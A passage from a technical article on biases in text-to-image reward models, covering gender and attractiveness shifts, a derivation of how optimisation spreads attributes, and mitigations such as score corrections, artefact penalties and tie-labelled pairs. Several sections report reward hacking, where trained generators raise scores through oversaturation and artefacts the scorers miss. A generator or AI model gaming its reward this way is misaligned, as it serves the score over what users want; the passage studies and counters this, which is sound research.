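The two audits found gender shifts in opposite directions. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that images classified as female became male more than 39% of the time with ImageReward and 26% with CLIP. Mannering and colleagues optimised 300 images with HPSv2.1 and found 61 changes from male to female and three from female to male.

These results are compatible because they came from different scorers. In the edited portraits, CLIP's score rose with "male" and fell with makeup. ImageReward's score rose with bushier eyebrows and fell when an edit added a necklace. HPSv2.1 responded most strongly to "attractive". If the people who labelled the training photographs applied that word to women more often, raising attractiveness could also make faces look more feminine.

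The prompts also differed, since occupation prompts can bring in stereotypes about who does a job, whereas the HPSv2.1 prompts asked only for a face, an attractive face or an unattractive one. The search for starting noise had also produced images of women in jobs for which the generators might usually draw men, which left more room for the images to shift back towards men.

The available results can't distinguish between these explanations. A direct test would run HPSv2.1, ImageReward and CLIP on both sets of prompts, with the same generator and gender classifier. It should also report each shift as a share of the faces that could have changed. For example, the 61 faces that changed to female were more than a fifth of the male faces, but the exact share depends on how many of the 300 faces were originally male.

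### Why probes and optimisation can disagree

A short derivation shows how an attribute can spread even if it has no effect on the score. Let f be the attribute that a probe tested and h another feature. Suppose the score near the starting picture is a · f + b · h. Ignoring K, a small optimisation step changes the attribute by approximately

Δf = η · (a · ‖∇f‖² + b · ∇f · ∇h).

The probe estimates a. The size of ∇f shows how easily a change in the noise alters the attribute, and the product ∇f · ∇h shows whether the two features tend to change together. Both depend on the generator.

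For example, suppose f is a smile and h is soft light, with a = 0.1, b = 0.5, ‖∇f‖² = 1 and ∇f · ∇h = −0.4. The bracket is then 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so smiles fade even though they raise the score. If a were 0 and ∇f · ∇h were +0.4, smiles would become stronger even though they had no direct effect on the score. The same calculation applies to training, with the generator's weights in place of the noise. PickScore's effect on apparent race could have arisen this way if the generator linked race to something else that raised the score.

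The generator also limits which pictures the optimisation can reach. With the same scorer, prompt and number of steps, predicted attractiveness rose by 0.72 for PixArt-α but by only 0.20 for SDXL-Turbo (from 0.49 to 0.69). In a simpler example, Eyring and colleagues rewarded one colour channel and penalised the other two. The car in the picture changed colour first, then the background, but the image never became a solid block of colour, which would have scored highest.

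### Artefacts that raise or escape the score

Training can also produce faults that no probe tested for. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that don't improve what it is meant to measure, or even make it worse.

Training with HPS made colours more vivid and often oversaturated, as expected from the saturation probe of HPSv2. In the larger of two Janus-Pro versions, this training raised a separate judge's aesthetic rating from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47. Duplicated limbs, distorted objects and blends such as a human body with a bear's head appeared under every reward tested, including those that checked for requested objects.

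Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing artefacts, to find out whether scorers detect such faults.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Image with artefacts higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward, a vision-language scorer | 86 | 92 | 24 |

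HPS did no better than chance at giving the higher score to the image without artefacts. It may not penalise artefacts, which would let them accumulate while training raised the score in other ways. The aesthetic predictor more often gave the higher score to the image with artefacts, by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce. ImageReward was clearly better than chance but wrong in almost a third of pairs. The images in a pair can differ in more than artefacts, so using masked editing to add a fault to a clean image would give a better estimate of the fault's effect on the score.

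Preference training can also weaken prompt following. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* trained the generator FLUX.2-dev with either PickScore or a new preference model built from about 5 million votes on the Arena leaderboard. A language-model judge rated both trained generators less faithful to the prompt than the original, and the gap grew with further training even as the optimised score kept rising.

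### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues propose correcting a finished score S with a prediction A of how attractive the face is:

Ŝ = S + β₀ · A + β₁.

They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

L = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ).

The first term keeps the corrected score close to the original. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

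The researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each generator and tested it on another 9,000. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four scorers and five generators, no correlation was above 0.11 after correction.

The scores changed little. For a linear correction, a fall from 0.33 to 0.09 implies a correlation of about 0.97 between the original and corrected scores. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the correction kept the useful part of the score. A face with misshapen eyes may look both less attractive and badly drawn, so the correction could partly cancel the deserved penalty for bad drawing. Comparing both sets of scores with human ratings of image fidelity would show whether this happens.

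The correction also doesn't fully correct comparisons between generators. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the mutual information, so the first term sets β₁ to keep each generator's average score nearly unchanged. A generator that draws only very attractive faces therefore keeps any advantage this gives its average. Fitting one correction to images from all the generators could reduce that advantage, but it could also remove real differences in quality that correlate with attractiveness.

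The method needs an attractiveness predictor, which has biases of its own, and the correction should be switched off when the prompt asks for attractiveness. A lower correlation doesn't guarantee safer optimisation, because optimising the noise could exploit errors in the predictor as well as in the scorer. Running ReNO again with the corrected score would test this.

### Random colour changes during training

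*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* tried to make its Arena reward model less sensitive to low-level image properties before any bias appeared. During training, the paper randomly changed every picture's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5%, shifted its hue slightly and added faint noise. The label stayed the same, so small colour differences became a less reliable guide to which picture had won.

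The paper's ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, test how to combine rewards but don't test the effect of the colour changes. The changes are also small. If winning pictures are on average 20% more saturated than losing ones, shifts of up to 5% will leave most of that difference visible. One could measure the benefit by training two otherwise identical models, one with the changes and one without, and running a saturation sweep on both.

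Stronger changes might work better but would remove more of the useful information. People may reasonably prefer good colour, and a model trained to ignore hue could miss the difference between a red car and an orange one. A drop in accuracy on prompts that name a colour would reveal this loss.

### Penalties for known faults

Hong and colleagues added a second reward, ArtifactReward, to the training. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. They refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, though this may overstate its accuracy if they also used any of those images to refine the wording.

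With the larger Janus-Pro, adding ArtifactReward to HPS training raised realism from 0.47 to 0.66 and lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.65 to 0.58. Some of that drop may be welcome, because oversaturated colours had probably inflated the aesthetic rating. But the penalty could also discourage surreal pictures. The refined question tells the model to ignore intentional surreal elements, but prompts for melting clocks or human–animal hybrids would test whether the model does.

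The Arena developers used a veto instead. After training an initial generator, they found two recurring failures, garbled text and photorealism when the prompt specified another style. If a detector finds either fault, the veto reduces a positive preference reward to zero and leaves a negative one unchanged. A picture earns no reward merely for avoiding a fault, which weakens the incentive to optimise for the detector.

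In comparisons using the Arena reward model, the generator trained with the veto beat the original generator 63.5% of the time. A generator that earned extra reward for passing the detectors won 52.6%, and one trained without detectors won 64.2%. The veto therefore didn't improve the overall win rate, but it did shift more of the wins towards prompt following and clean text.

The veto also discards information, because two flagged pictures with preference rewards of 0.2 and 2.0 both receive zero, even if one is much better apart from a misspelled sign. Both kinds of penalty cover only faults that a detector can recognise, so developers have to keep checking the generator for new faults.

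### Different instructions for annotators

Asking annotators a different question could reduce a bias before it enters the training data. In Mannering and colleagues' study, people's preference for attractive faces was weaker when they ranked images by fidelity than when they ranked them by aesthetic preference.

The leaderboard simulation suggests the practical improvement may be small. The Elo ratings imply that attractive generated faces would beat less attractive photographs in about 66% of comparisons under the fidelity instruction and 68% under the aesthetic one. The researchers also suggest asking annotators to describe and rate each image before ranking it, as ImageReward's annotators did, and giving them more time. People who took longer showed less bias, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

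Nobody trained a reward model on the two sets of answers, so the effect on its scores is unknown. An instruction about fidelity could also discard legitimate judgments of composition, colour and mood. Collecting separate answers about fidelity and taste would preserve both and let developers choose how much weight to give each.

### Training on pairs that should tie

Counterfactual pairs can also serve as training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a method for text reward models that adds pairs labelled as ties. For example, two answers that don't address the question are labelled equally good, even if one has neat bullet points. This teaches the model not to reward formatting when the content is irrelevant.

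For an image reward model, a developer could label two versions of a portrait as a tie and count it as half a win for each. If d is the score difference, the training loss is

−½ · log sigmoid(d) − ½ · log sigmoid(−d),

which is smallest when d is zero. The main risk comes from the editing tool, because tie labels also teach the model to ignore any off-target change that the edits share, such as smoother skin. Putting both versions through the same tool would reduce this problem. The developer should then test the model on a different editor's pairs and check that it still matches human choices on ordinary pictures.

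Another option is to train the generator to treat groups equally. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen et al., 2026) applies this to a language model, using prompts that differ only in race or gender. The method that did best in open-ended tests swaps the demographic words in one group's answers, scores both groups' answers under the same prompt so that the scores are comparable, and penalises any gap between the two groups' average scores.

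All four tested objectives slowed the growth of bias during training while retaining most of the gain in helpfulness, but none prevented bias from growing. A similar method for images could compare pictures of male and female nurses under the prompt "a photo of a nurse". Equal average scores wouldn't necessarily mean equal quality, though. If the scorer unfairly favours female nurses, training could close the gap by making their pictures worse.

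Equal treatment is also the wrong goal when the difference matters. Demir and colleagues therefore labelled each pair by whether the answer should stay the same, should change or could reasonably do either. Developers of image models would need similar labels, because the images of the male and female nurses should no longer score equally when the prompt asks for a female nurse.
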